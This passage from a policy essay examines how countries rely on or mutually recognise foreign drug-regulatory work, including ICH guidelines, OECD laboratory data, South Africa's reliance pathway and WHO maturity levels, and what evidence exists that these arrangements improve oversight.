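Countries join PIC/S anyway, so a modest reward may be enough to get regulators to submit to an outside assessment. Training and a better reputation with importers presumably help. It is less clear whether the assessment leads to safer medicines, and Indonesia's experience is discouraging. Its drug agency joined in 2012. In 2022, more than 200 Indonesian children died in an outbreak of kidney failure that the authorities linked to medicinal syrups containing toxic industrial chemicals. Indonesian companies had made syrups for the home market with contaminated ingredients.

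We cannot know how Indonesian factories would have performed if the agency had never joined, and one disaster does not show average quality. But testing ingredients is a basic part of GMP, and ten years of membership had not ensured that local manufacturers did it. A study of several countries before and after they joined would be far more informative, but there does not appear to be one.

### Factories that serve strict and weak markets

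Besides neglecting the factories that supply its own people, a country can export bad medicines to places where they are unlikely to be noticed. Roger Bate and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Poor Quality Drugs and Global Trade* (2014) by testing 1,470 samples of antibiotics and tuberculosis medicines labelled as made in India. They bought the samples in Africa, India and five middle-income countries elsewhere. About 11% failed a basic test of the active ingredient. Most of those contained the right ingredient but too little of it.

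These weak medicines turned up more often among unregistered products in Africa than in India or the other countries. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same drug from the same manufacturer, so worse companies selling to Africa can't fully explain it. They concluded that Indian companies, or the traders who export for them, probably vary quality by destination. Some of the difference could have other causes, such as heat during storage. But if the researchers are right, some companies can make proper medicine but do so only for places where somebody might check it.

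The contaminated cough syrups partly fit this explanation. In October 2022, WHO issued an alert about four syrups that the Indian company Maiden Pharmaceuticals had made for export to the Gambia, where about 70 children died of kidney failure. The Gambia had no laboratory of its own to test medicines. India's government disputed the finding, saying its tests of retained samples found no contamination. Three years later, another Indian company's cough syrup killed at least 20 children in India. Weak oversight in either the exporting or the importing country can let such products through.

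Importing countries with strict standards do not always get good medicines either. The National Academies note that the FDA and other regulators repeatedly found quality problems at Indian factories that wanted to export to their countries. In the United States, contaminated eye drops caused infections that led to blindness and deaths. GAO reports that the FDA inspected the factory and found it had not followed procedures to prevent contamination.

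It therefore matters what an importing country checks. An FDA inspection gives an Indian factory a reason to improve the products it sells to Americans, but the company may run other lines or factories to a lower standard. Assessing the national inspectorate could do more, because the same inspectors may visit factories that make medicines for local patients, but only if the assessors look at that part of their work. The figures Public Citizen demanded on actual inspections and penalties would help, particularly if they were separate for export and domestic factories.

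### Which part did the work

Both agreements between the United States and Europe offered companies and regulators fewer duplicate inspections, so that benefit cannot explain why the first failed and the second succeeded. But the method of assessing inspectorates for entry had changed a great deal. In 1999, the FDA had a list of criteria and no settled way to apply them. From 2014, it could watch experienced auditors test each inspectorate, and it could admit the ones that passed without waiting for the others.

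By then the FDA also had more foreign factories to inspect and the backing of a new law, so the assessment was not the only reason it accepted European inspections. I suspect the growing workload made the FDA willing to rely on other regulators, and the observed audits made it comfortable doing so. Neither is evidence that European inspections improved.

We know least about the later checks. The National Academies report that the agreement requires an audit of each EU authority every five or six years, and that governments often fail to anticipate the cost of such upkeep. That interval gives a country time to cut back once it has qualified, but an inspectorate is hard to run down and then rebuild before the next audit. The FDA's new inspectors need two or three years of experience before they can inspect a foreign factory alone, so a regulator that let its experienced staff go after one audit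 would have to start replacing them well before the next.

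## Drug trials and laboratory tests: common guidelines for data

A regulator can judge foreign evidence more easily if researchers everywhere produce it in the same way. Two international bodies have written rules for this. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes guidelines on how companies should develop and test medicines, but each regulator remains free to reject the data. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a narrower system for laboratory safety tests, in which governments have to accept each other's data. Countries with much weaker oversight than the founders have joined both systems. This makes the two systems a better test of whether joining raises standards than the agreement between the United States and Europe on factory inspections.

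### From concept paper to national rule

American, European and Japanese regulators founded ICH with their drug industries in 1990. By June 2026, it had 25 members (regulators and industry associations) and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026).

ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021) describes how ICH starts work on a guideline. Any member or observer can propose a topic. A management committee recommends proposals to the Assembly, where every member has a seat, and the Assembly decides whether to go ahead. A small group then writes a concept paper, ideally within two months, explaining the problem and the questions a guideline would have to settle.

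Experts from regulators and companies next draft a technical document. All the members, including industry, have to agree on it before the regulators adopt it as a draft. Each regulator then consults the public at home, the experts revise the text, and the regulators adopt the final version and put it into effect in their own countries or regions. Companies have no vote on the final text, but their role in the draft gives them a good deal of influence over it.

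ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, first issued in 1996, describes the duties of the doctors who run a trial, the company that sponsors it and the committees that review its ethics. Its latest revision grew out of a 2018 paper, and ICH adopted the main text in January 2025. An annex on newer kinds of trial, such as those patients can take part in from home, followed on 3 June 2026. According to GMP Compliance's *EMA publishes Consolidated ICH E6(R3) Guideline*, European regulators adopted the annex three weeks later, and it takes effect in Europe in January 2027.

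Countries can adopt a guideline without making it law. EU law requires those running a trial to take appropriate account of the guideline on good clinical practice. The FDA publishes the same guideline as non-binding guidance, although its binding rules require good clinical practice in the foreign trials it relies on. Some guidelines fit poorly with national law. Citeline's *Differences Put Aside As ICH Finalizes Guide On Post Approval Changes* reports criticism that a guideline on changes to medicines after approval was incompatible with EU law. ICH still finalised it in 2019.

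A regulator that wants to join ICH must already apply three guidelines, on good clinical practice, the manufacture of active ingredients and how long medicines keep. *ICH Reform*, by the Assembly's then chair (Lindström-Gommers, 2016), explains that the regulator must also have attended at least three meetings in the previous two years and supplied experts to working groups. Once admitted, it must plan to apply five more guidelines within five years. Four cover side-effect reporting and medical terminology, and the fifth sets a common format for applications to sell a medicine. ICH expects members to adopt the rest as soon as possible. Observers have none of these duties.

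Some countries have done part of this work before joining. A 2024 survey found that Nigeria and South Africa, then still observers, had already adopted the guidelines on good clinical practice and on the shelf life of medicines. Both became members in November 2025. The prospect of membership may have led them to upgrade, but they might have adopted these guidelines anyway, and publishing a guideline costs far less than building a competent regulator.

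### How closely members follow the guidelines

ICH distinguishes between implementing a guideline and adhering to it. A regulator implements a guideline when it declares adoption complete, usually by publishing the text. It adheres to the guideline if it then applies it consistently. Implementation can be quick. For example, the Egyptian Drug Authority (2026) formally adopted ICH's guidelines on the quality of medicines in a single notice.

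The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a British research organisation, has surveyed regulators and companies about implementation of the guidelines and adherence to them. The 2024 survey covered 19 regulators and 26 companies, and GMP Publishing's *ICH* reports the results. Among newer members, implementation and adherence for the five priority guidelines rose from 47% in 2019 to 64% in 2021 and 73% in 2024. For later guidelines, it rose from 70% in 2021 to 79% in 2024.

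These averages are hard to interpret. The 2021 survey covered six newer members and the 2024 survey covered ten. In 2024, nine of the ten applied at least 80% of the priority guidelines and the lowest score was 40%. That would give an average of at least 76%, so the researchers must have calculated the 73% on some other basis. Use of the guidelines probably rose, but I would not put much weight on the size of the increase.

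The founders and two other long-standing members, Canada and Switzerland, had implemented between 86% and 100% of a selection of later guidelines but adhered to between 28% and 86% of them. Several of the guidelines dated only from 2022, so regulators may still have been learning to use them. A country that checked only whether its partners had implemented the guidelines would still have overestimated their adherence.

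The survey is also a poor measure of strictness. It counts a modified guideline as adequately implemented only if the change is justified and does not increase the regulatory burden. A regulator that demanded an extra safety test could therefore score worse than one that copied the guideline word for word. Companies report on how regulators behave in practice, and they have little reason to complain about a lenient one. Regulators also tend to rate themselves favourably. RAPS reports that in 2019, all the regulators that had modified guidelines considered their changes justified.

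Regulators may be slow to adopt a guideline for reasons other than unwillingness. *ICH survey shows strong level of guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2021) lists several, including a lack of capacity, conflicts with local requirements and a poor understanding of the text. ICH pays for some training, which should help regulators understand the guidelines. It also uses the surveys to decide which newer members may stand for election to its management committee. A committee seat is a small reward, but it gives members some reason to keep adopting guidelines after they join.

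### China after 2017

China joined ICH in June 2017, and its regulator soon published a timetable for the five priority guidelines. From 2018, a company could start a clinical trial if the regulator raised no objection within 60 working days, whereas many had waited more than a year for permission. China wrote that limit into its revised drug law in 2019, and new rules on good clinical practice, modelled on ICH's, took effect in July 2020. The centre that reviews applications had fewer than 200 staff in 2015 and several hundred by 2018.

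Much of this began before China joined. In July 2015, the regulator told companies to check the trial data behind 1,622 pending applications and threatened to punish fraud. The companies withdrew most of the applications. In August, the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered an overhaul of drug approvals. By the review centre's own count, the queue of applications fell from a peak of about 22,000 in 2015 to about 8,200 at the end of 2016 and 4,000 at the end of 2017. About three-quarters of that fall came before 2017, the year China joined.

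China may have started some reforms to qualify for ICH membership, so the timing does not rule out an effect of ICH. But with 22,000 applications waiting and good reason to doubt its companies' trial data, the government had little need for a foreign incentive. ICH also does not require a 60-day limit or a larger staff.

ICH membership probably had its largest effect on the content of China's new rules. China needed a format for applications and a system for reporting side effects, and ICH had both ready. China's regulator also kept implementing guidelines after the first few years. *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that the recent rise in the use of later guidelines came from Brazil, China and Turkey. These rules apply to medicines for Chinese patients as well as to exports, so a country is less likely than with factories to improve only what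 foreigners see.

The most plausible account is that China's government had already decided to reform and that ICH gave it detailed rules and a timetable. A government with no such plans might have adopted the same rules and changed much less.

### Sintilimab and the limits of common rules

China's membership of ICH did not oblige other regulators to accept its trial data, as the companies behind sintilimab discovered. This antibody works much like toripalimab. Innovent, a Chinese company, developed it with the American company Eli Lilly, and they asked the FDA to approve it with chemotherapy for a common type of lung cancer. Their main trial randomised 397 patients, all in China. Patients given sintilimab with chemotherapy typically went 8.9 months before their cancer worsened or they died, compared with 5.0 months for those given chemotherapy alone.

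FDA officials doubted that patients from a single country could represent Americans. They also objected that the trial did not compare sintilimab with the treatment American doctors by then routinely gave, a similar antibody with chemotherapy, so it could not show whether sintilimab was as good. Its main measure was the time until the cancer worsened, but the officials wanted evidence on how long patients lived. The companies had not consulted the FDA about the design before running the trial.

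In February 2022, the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run another trial before approval. The FDA rejected the application in March and recommended a trial in several countries comparing the drug with standard treatment. Lilly later returned its rights to the drug outside China.

Most of these objections would have applied even if every hospital had followed the good clinical practice guideline perfectly. That guideline helps a regulator trust that patients existed, gave consent and had the results the company reports. It does not determine which treatment the new drug should be compared with, and the right comparison can differ between countries.

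A separate ICH guideline, from 2017, covers how to design trials that run in several regions so that more regulators will accept them. It could not help a trial that had run in only one country. Some companies also reported in a survey that China and Japan applied the guideline differently from one disease to another, according to DIA Global Forum's *Meeting Highlights*.

Japan was long reluctant to accept foreign data. The Medicine Maker reports that Japan helped found ICH in 1990, but its regulator did not agree to consider data from global trials in all applications until 2008, and then only if the safety studies included Japanese patients. Japanese patients used to wait an average of three years longer than Americans or Europeans for new medicines. Even when regulators accept the same data, they can reach different conclusions. Researchers compared 100 important medicines that both the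 FDA and the European Medicines Agency had approved, typically on the same studies, and found that the approved uses differed for 30%.

Apart from its plans for more foreign inspections, the FDA's position has changed little since 2022. In April 2025, it approved penpulimab, another Chinese antibody, for nasopharyngeal carcinoma, based partly on a trial that ran only in China. As with toripalimab, a large American trial would have been difficult because the disease is rare in the United States. A company with a drug for a common cancer will probably still need trial patients from outside China.

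### Laboratory data that governments must accept

The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system does oblige governments to accept foreign results. It covers laboratory safety tests, many of them on animals, for chemicals such as medicines, pesticides and cosmetics.

In the 1970s, American investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing laboratories, had fabricated results. The United States responded with rules on good laboratory practice, which require laboratories to plan and record each study so that an inspector can reconstruct what they did. The OECD adopted its own version in 1981. Its members agreed to accept a safety test from any other member if the laboratory had followed the OECD's rules and standard test methods.

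Under a further agreement in 1989, each country runs a monitoring programme whose inspectors visit laboratories and audit individual studies. About once every ten years, inspectors from other countries evaluate each programme. They watch the local inspectors at work in a laboratory, much as the FDA's experts watched audits of European drug inspectorates. The OECD system therefore has checks on both the laboratories and the governments that vouch for them, whereas ICH relies mainly on surveys.

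Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997. A newcomer joins provisionally and must accept the other countries' data straight away, but they don't have to accept its data until its monitoring programme passes an evaluation. It therefore has a good reason to get the programme through that evaluation. India set up a monitoring authority in 2002 and became a full participant in 2011. Argentina, Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have also joined fully.

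India's case is better evidence than China's that recognition can lead a country to build oversight. India created a new inspectorate for a purpose closely tied to the scheme, and its laboratories could not get the full benefit until foreign inspectors had approved the inspectorate. But the improvement was narrow. Certification is voluntary for Indian laboratories, so the scheme offers most to those that want foreign customers, and good laboratory records do not stop a factory from putting a toxic solvent in cough syrup.

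The National Academies cite an OECD estimate that its work on chemicals saves €309 million a year across all sectors. The OECD calculates such figures by estimating how many tests companies would otherwise have repeated for different markets, multiplying by the cost of the tests and subtracting the cost of running the programme. The total is uncertain because nobody can observe how many tests companies would have repeated. It also doesn't measure the quality of the tests, since sharing mediocre tests could save as much money as sharing good ones.

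Governments promise only to accept the data. Each can still decide that a chemical is too dangerous to sell, which probably made it easier to agree to a binding rule. It also helps that a Canadian regulator can learn much the same thing from a rat study in India as an Indian regulator can. The same is true of a test of an AI model's abilities.

### Who writes the rules

Most of the countries that adopt these rules did not write them. ICH had more than 60 guidelines by 2016, the year before China joined, so a new member takes on many rules it never voted on. Critics object that rich countries and large companies write rules to suit themselves and everyone else has to copy them.

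In *From Brussels to the World*, legal scholar Katrina Perehudoff (2024) describes four ways European drug law reaches poorer countries. The EU can offer trade or membership in return for adopting its rules, or it can persuade and train foreign officials. Companies and governments may follow European rules because doing so saves money or opens the European market. Other countries copy rules they admire, as Argentina, Chile and Mexico did with the EU's definition of a rare disease.

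Rules that serve commercial interests can spread between countries in the same way as safety standards, as happened in Turkey. European drug companies complained that they were losing €250 million because Turkey did not protect their test data. Such protection stops makers of cheaper generic versions from relying on the original company's trials for a set number of years, which delays competition. Turkey's customs agreement with the EU did not require it, but Turkey hoped to join the EU and introduced six years of protection in 2005. In Peru and Colombia, five years of similar protection did not make medicines safer, and it cost the health systems an estimated $5.4 million and $10.7 million respectively in lost savings.

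Other European rules do protect people abroad. A company that wants to sell a medicine in the EU must show that its trials met ethical standards wherever they took place, which matters most in countries where local protection is weak. European regulators also work with experts from the countries concerned to assess some medicines meant only for use outside the EU. In November 2018, they gave a favourable opinion on the first fully oral treatment for African sleeping sickness, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo approved it the next month. Perehudoff notes that no systematic studies have examined the EU's overall effect on medicines in other countries, so nobody can say whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

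A related complaint is that ICH has lowered standards in its founding countries. Joel Lexchin, a Canadian health policy professor, told The Medicine Maker that ICH often settles on the lowest common denominator, citing a 2002 study by John Abraham. Abraham argued that regulators and companies had used the language of scientific progress to justify looser toxicology tests. ICH's own history confirms that it shortened some tests, including long-term toxicity studies in animals other than rodents, which it cut from twelve months to nine. ICH says this spares animals without making medicines less safe. Testing that claim would require data on how often the last three months of these studies had revealed a danger missed in the first nine.

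Pierre-Louis Lezotre, a drug company executive who wrote a book on harmonisation, replied that experts from many countries should produce better standards than experts from one, and that standards are no lower than they were 40 years ago. His first point is reasonable if the experts want the same thing, but company experts also want cheaper trials. His second proves little, since standards might have risen further without ICH. Andreas Seiter of the World Bank made a better case for common rules. He expected weaker manufacturers to resist harmonisation because it tends to raise standards, which benefits stronger international companies. If he was right, the rules can favour large firms and still give patients better medicines.

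ICH has also given newer members more say. Regulators have made the final decisions on guidelines since 2012, and China's regulator joined the management committee in 2018. Brazil's regulator won a seat the following year and expected more influence over international rules, according to Citeline's *Brazilian Regulator Wins Place On ICH Management Committee*. Brazil and China can spare experts for week-long meetings abroad, but smaller regulators may struggle to do so, and members and observers pay their own way. Observers also have no vote and no automatic right to put experts on drafting groups. A small regulator can therefore use ICH's guidelines freely but has little chance of changing them.

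## Countries that rely on foreign drug approvals

Many small regulators that cannot shape international guidelines approve a new medicine largely because the FDA or the European Medicines Agency already has. They can do this without an agreement, and nobody assesses them first or accepts their approvals in return. One-way reliance therefore makes free-riding easy and has no entry test like the one that gave India a reason to set up a laboratory inspectorate. It can also bring medicines to patients sooner, which is one reason WHO encourages it.

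### What the local regulator still checks

A country that relies on foreign drug approvals first lists the regulators whose approvals it will accept. Britain has a large regulator of its own, but it also accepts approvals from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States. *Regulatory Reliance Pathways* (Gnaneshwari, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2025) describes Britain's two routes. Britain aims to decide within 60 days if the foreign approval is less than two years old, and within 110 days for complex products and approvals up to ten years old.

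The company applies with proof of the foreign approval and, if possible, the full assessment report behind it. The local regulator first checks that the product is the same, which can take work because companies often change a medicine's factory, suppliers or tests after approval. In South Africa, some applications included changes that the foreign regulator was still reviewing, and finding the missing paperwork slowed the process (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance*).

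The regulator then checks what differs locally. Many medicines spoil faster in hot, humid countries, so it checks how long the product keeps in the local climate. It also approves the label, which tells doctors who should and should not take the medicine. Some regulators stop there. Others do an abridged review, reading the foreign report and checking selected parts of the company's evidence. After approval, the local regulator still has to follow up reports of side effects and get bad batches out of pharmacies, since the FDA will not do that in other countries.

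### Who relies on whom in Latin America

In *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products*, Durán, Cañás and colleagues (2021) searched the rules of 20 regulators covering 34 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. Thirteen of the regulators either recognised foreign approvals outright or gave medicines with a foreign approval a shorter review. Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Honduras, Nicaragua and Venezuela did neither. All 13 trusted the American, European and Canadian regulators, and ten also trusted those of Australia, Japan and Switzerland. Paraguay trusted the most foreign regulators, with 15, followed by Colombia with 14.

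These were the rules in 2019 and 2020, but they do not show how often regulators used them. Argentina, at least, used them heavily, since up to 80% of the new drugs it approved in 2016 already had American or European approval.

Most of the 13 countries set no limits on which medicines could qualify, but Ecuador recognised a foreign approval only if the active ingredient was on its national list of essential medicines and the foreign regulator had not used a fast-track procedure. Fifteen Caribbean states share a regulator that also considers only medicines on certain lists of essential products. The regulator recommends a medicine to its members, which then have 60 days to confirm the approval.

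The Pan American Health Organization, WHO's office for the Americas, has assessed drug regulators since 2009 and named the best of them as reference authorities. Six are in Latin America, and passing the assessment made them credible enough for several smaller neighbours with weaker regulators to rely on them. But it did not lead to mutual recognition among the six, no two of which accepted each other's approvals.

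### South Africa's backlog

South Africa's current regulator, SAHPRA, began work in 2018 with about 16,000 unfinished applications. About half were for permission to sell a medicine, and most of the rest were for changes to one already on the market. Its predecessor had reviewed every medicine from scratch, and between 2011 and 2017 it took a median of 2,092 days, nearly six years, to register one. A new law allowed SAHPRA to rely on foreign regulators, and in 2019 it started a separate project to clear the queue.

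Danks and colleagues first compared how long abridged and full reviews took within that project, then compared their costs in *The Economic Impact of Reliance on an African Medicines Regulatory Authority* (2025). The hours and costs in the table are for reviewing the evidence on how companies make each medicine and, for generics, the evidence that the copy acts in the body like the original.

| Median per application | Abridged review | Full review |
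|---|---|---|
| Days to approve a new drug | 446 | 619 |
| Assessors' hours, new drug | 19.4 | 60.5 |
| Assessors' cost, new drug | $636 | $2,773 |
| Assessors' hours, generic | 24.6 | 84.7 |
| Assessors' cost, generic | $855 | $4,602 |

For a new drug, reliance cut the assessors' hours by about two-thirds but the wait for approval by only 28%. One reason the wait didn't fall further is that a committee of outside clinical experts had to endorse each clinical decision, and it met irregularly and was reluctant to follow foreign conclusions. Of 50 new drugs given an abridged clinical review, 37 received a South African label with extra warnings about who should not take them. Danks and colleagues attribute these additions mainly to a lack of trust in reliance. The additions could also have been sensible caution, and nobody has checked whether the stricter labels helped patients.

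The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of reliance. An application qualified for the shorter route only if the company could supply a full foreign report, and assessors noticed that large multinationals did this more often. Their applications might have moved faster anyway, though better paperwork is unlikely to explain a threefold difference in hours.

Accepting foreign factory inspections saved even more time. SAHPRA needs about six months to complete its own inspection of a factory, but two or three hours to check the factory's compliance from another regulator's documents.

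SAHPRA finished clearing the backlog in December 2022, more than a year late according to Medical Brief's *SAHPRA clears backlog of new drugs registrations, but 'still too slow'*. Reliance cannot account for most of the clearance, because only 20–30% of the applications to sell a medicine qualified for it. *Evaluation of the Performance of the South Africa Regulatory Agency* reports that companies also agreed to withdraw about 3,000 applications after a survey of the queue, so those needed no review.

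Hattingh, Joubert and Viljoen (2026), in *Transitioning regulatory authorities in South Africa*, report that the median time to approve a new drug fell from 2,124 days in 2018 to 783 in 2020, while approvals rose from 15 to 155. During those years, the regulator also gained the right to keep the fees it charged, replaced paper files with electronic ones and hired outside assessors from other countries. The difference between abridged and full reviews within the project is therefore better evidence about the effect of reliance than the much larger improvement in the regulator as a whole.

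### Recognition with nothing in return

Georgia went further than South Africa. Since 2009, it has let companies sell medicines approved by the FDA, the European Medicines Agency or certain other foreign regulators, and Georgia does not reassess the evidence. It did not ask those regulators to accept its decisions in return. This gives a small country access to medicines without the cost of repeating the reviews or years of negotiation.

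The arrangement also gives Georgia's regulator no reason to improve. Foreign approvals are just as useful to Georgia whether its own inspectors are good or bad, and Georgian manufacturers gain no access to foreign markets. Under the OECD's laboratory scheme, by contrast, a country must meet the scheme's standards before other members have to accept its data.

In *Safe to Follow*, Crampton (2023) proposes a similar system for New Zealand, which would automatically approve any medicine that two trusted foreign regulators have approved, unless it had a compelling reason not to. Crampton is the chief economist of a think tank supported by business leaders. New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, has about 60 staff, while the part of the FDA that reviews drugs has almost 5,000. Crampton doubts that Medsafe will often find a danger that two much larger agencies missed.

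Two groups of economics students tested the idea for Crampton. The first group found that Medsafe had refused 12 drugs between 2006 and 2022 and later approved nine of them. The group found no clear case in which Medsafe had kept out a drug that two foreign regulators had approved and then withdrawn. Automatic approval would have made the breast cancer drug Herceptin available nine or ten years earlier. The second group looked at a sample of drugs that foreign regulators had withdrawn and found that Medsafe generally acted at about the same time as they did.

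This is reasonable evidence that New Zealand's own reviews rarely stop a dangerous drug. But counting refusals misses the other effects of a review, including the label changes that were so common in South Africa, and it leaves out drugs that companies never submitted. Crampton acknowledges that the trouble of applying may keep out some bad drugs along with many good ones. New Zealand would also keep Medsafe to monitor safety, while a government looking for savings might not be so careful.

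### How reliance could weaken a regulator

Relying on the FDA's decisions places almost no burden on the FDA, which has already reviewed the drugs. The more serious objection is that reliance harms the country that adopts those decisions.

Drug reviewers learn to judge evidence through practice. If a regulator stops reviewing new drugs, its experienced reviewers will retire or leave, and nobody will be able to train their successors. The regulator will then struggle to tell good foreign decisions from bad ones, or to decide what to do when doctors report unexpected side effects. Rebuilding this expertise could take years, and a finance minister would have little reason to fund it while foreign approvals were free.

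The foreign decisions may also be wrong for the country that copies them. Durán (2022), in *The downside of Regulatory Reliance*, argues that Latin America imports the weaknesses of US and European drug approval. US and European regulators approve some drugs early because of an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and expect the company to show later that patients live longer or better. Companies often fail to do so. Durán cites a finding that about half of the new cancer drugs approved in Europe still lacked such evidence five years later.

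Early approval can make sense for a regulator that can order more trials and withdraw the drug if the results are poor. Paraguay cannot order an American company to run a trial, and a regulator with few staff may not act when the results come in. Among the 13 Latin American and Caribbean regulators that relied on foreign approvals, only Ecuador's refused to recognise fast-track approvals.

Crampton is less worried by early approvals. The FDA approved 66 cancer uses through its accelerated programme between 2009 and 2022, and companies or the FDA later withdrew 15 of them because the drugs did not help patients, not because they were unsafe. Crampton argues that New Zealand's funding agency probably would not have bought these drugs. That is some reassurance for countries where an agency checks value for money, but where patients pay for their own medicines, an expensive cancer drug that does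 not work can ruin a family financially.

Even a well-founded approval reflects the patients and hospitals of the country that granted it. A drug that needs frequent blood tests may be suitable in Boston but not in a district without a laboratory. The relying country has no vote on the decision and often cannot see the full reasoning behind it. South African applicants signed more than 130 letters allowing foreign regulators to share their reports with SAHPRA, the South African regulator, but SAHPRA obtained fewer than five unredacted reports by asking those regulators directly.

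Reliance can also spread one regulator's mistakes to other countries. If Mexico relies on the FDA and El Salvador relies on Mexico, El Salvador may believe that two regulators have examined a drug when only one has. Durán and colleagues warn that such chains are hard to detect because regulators' databases do not clearly show which approvals relied on another regulator's work.

There is little evidence that reliance has weakened regulators. Three of the seven Latin American regulators that refused reliance were reference authorities, compared with three of the 13 that used it. This is consistent with reliance weakening regulators, but the sample is tiny, and strong regulators have less need to rely on others. Brazil, for example, could refuse because governments had supported its regulator for years and companies could not ignore such a large market. Honduras also refused, though it had neither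 advantage.

How a country relies on foreign drug approvals probably matters more than whether it does. South African assessors reported that abridged reviews were good training for new colleagues, who learned from foreign reports how to evaluate a product and ask companies better questions. A regulator that automatically accepts foreign approvals gets none of that practice. But for a country with hardly any qualified reviewers, the alternative to reliance is a long delay or a superficial review of its own, and neither would do much to improve its reviewers' skills.

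### Where the saved time went

Supporters of reliance reply that regulators can stop repeating foreign reviews and move scarce staff to work that no foreign agency will do for them, such as inspecting local factories and monitoring side effects. This is a good argument for allowing reliance. But regulators rarely publish figures that would show whether staff moved to this work, and South Africa's detailed records of time and money are not enough to establish whether they did.

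The 103 South African applications that had abridged reviews cost an average of about $785 each, compared with about $4,215 for the 85 that had full reviews. At those rates, reliance saved roughly $353,000. (Danks and colleagues give a saving of $277,413, but they subtracted one group's total cost from the other's without adjusting for the groups' different sizes.) SAHPRA budgets about $135,000 a year for laboratory tests of ordinary medicines already on sale, so the saving could have paid for more than two years of testing.

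Danks and colleagues argue that regulators could spend such savings on safety monitoring, but they do not report that SAHPRA did. Outside funders supported most of the assessors hired for the backlog project, so some of the money was probably not SAHPRA's to redirect. The assessors were also needed to review the thousands of applications still waiting.

The way regulators are funded may also draw staff toward new applications and away from monitoring approved medicines. SAHPRA, South Africa's medicines regulator, got 58% of its 2022–23 revenue from application fees and most of the rest from the government. Much of its work after approval brings in no fee, so an assessor who finishes a review early earns the agency more by starting another application than by investigating a suspicious batch.

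An annual charge on companies could help correct this. In a survey of 33 people, mostly from drug companies, 20 said their organisation would consider paying such a charge to help regulators reach a higher WHO level. These companies benefit from faster approvals, so it seems fair to ask them to pay for some of the oversight that should follow.

There is good evidence that relying on foreign approvals has sped up access to medicines in South Africa, but not that it has strengthened oversight. Hattingh and colleagues still list monitoring of medicines after approval among the country's priorities for improvement. A country could approve new American drugs quickly without checking whether the tablets in its pharmacies are genuine. Reliance on foreign approvals also doesn't help with medicines that no foreign regulator has reviewed, such as Indonesia's contaminated syrups.

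### WHO's levels and its list of trusted regulators

WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool measures oversight more directly. It rates regulators against 268 indicators, which cover inspections, laboratory tests and the monitoring of side effects as well as approvals. WHO then assigns each regulator one of four maturity levels, which it describes as follows.

| Level | State of the regulatory system |
|---|---|
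| 1 | Some elements exist |
| 2 | Performs essential functions only partially |
| 3 | Stable and works well as a whole |
| 4 | Advanced and continuously improving |

To reach level 3, a regulator must meet every indicator for the first two levels and at least 90% of those for the third, and be working on the rest. It first assesses itself and drafts a plan to fix its weaknesses. WHO then verifies the assessment and follows the regulator's progress.

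Relying on foreign approvals will not move a country far up this scale. Of the 152 indicators for level 3, only 23 concern the approval of medicines. WHO considers that a level 2 regulator can ensure the quality of medicines if it relies on regulators at level 3 or 4, so a government satisfied with good foreign approvals could stay at level 2. To go higher, it has to set up the inspections, laboratories and monitoring that other countries can't provide.

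South Africa's progress has been uneven. It reached level 3 for vaccines in 2022, and WHO confirmed in August 2026 that it had kept that level, according to SAHPRA (2026). But allAfrica reported that SAHPRA was still seeking level 3 for medicines in March 2026, more than three years after it cleared the backlog.

WHO also uses the levels to decide which regulators others can trust. It is replacing its older label, "stringent regulatory authorities", which depended largely on an agency's status in ICH, with a list of WHO-Listed Authorities. A regulator needs at least level 3 to apply and must then pass a separate evaluation of its performance in practice. WHO lists each regulator for particular products and functions, so another country could trust its vaccine inspections without trusting everything it does.

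WHO (2025) counted 39 listed agencies in August 2025, when it added those of Britain, Canada and Japan. Many more are on a transitional list and have until 31 March 2027 to complete the evaluation, according to Devex's *WHO's new listed authority scheme and its benefits*. WHO has been less demanding with medical devices. Its *List of transitional WLAs MD*, from July 2026, is based on which regulators WHO already recognised and on membership of the management committee of an international regulators' forum. For up to five years, therefore, WHO will again accept membership in place of measured performance.

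The list makes reliance safer because the regulators on it have been tested. It sets no requirements for the countries that copy their decisions, so it can't stop free-riding by itself.

### How many countries have moved up

WHO placed 50 countries at level 3 or 4 in October 2018, 53 by November 2020 and 56 by April 2022. *How could more efficient use of reliance improve access* (Gray, 2025) cites 58 from WHO's report for 2022–23. The number at level 1 fell only from 100 to 98 between 2018 and 2022. Even these small changes may partly reflect better information. By May 2022, only 88 of WHO's 194 member states had been through any benchmarking, and 58 of those had only assessed themselves.

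More countries have qualified since. Ten African countries had reached level 3 by August 2026, according to the consultancy Sathguru's *Africa's Regulatory Transformation*, and in April 2026 Kazakhstan became the first country in Central Asia to do so (WHO 2026). No study appears to have established why these countries improved, or whether those that relied more on foreign approvals improved faster. Many had help from WHO and donors, and governments that were willing to spend money on regulation. The benchmarks may also have helped. The Gates Foundation's *WHO Global Benchmarking Tool* points out that weaker regulators previously had no agreed measure of a good regulator and no systematic way to get credit for improving.

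Vaccines developed in a country at level 1 or 2 cannot receive WHO's prequalification, which manufacturers generally need to sell to United Nations agencies. A government with a vaccine industry therefore has a commercial reason to reach level 3. South Africa reached it for vaccines before medicines, and WHO's *List of transitional WLAs* shows Vietnam at level 3 for vaccines only. Tanzania is on the same list for medicines, so access to the vaccine market cannot be the only motive. Still, the chance to export vaccines gives a government a much stronger reason to invest in oversight than free access to foreign approvals does.

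## When a recognised assessor gets it wrong: implants, aircraft and software

WHO's list helps countries choose which drug regulators to trust. But a trusted assessor can still make a serious mistake, and every country that accepted its result then has the same problem. This happened with breast implants in Europe and with an American airliner. Governments that accept each other's software security certificates had a less dramatic problem. The same certificate could mean different things depending on who issued it, so the governments agreed to limit which certificates they would recognise.

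### Breast implants with a European certificate

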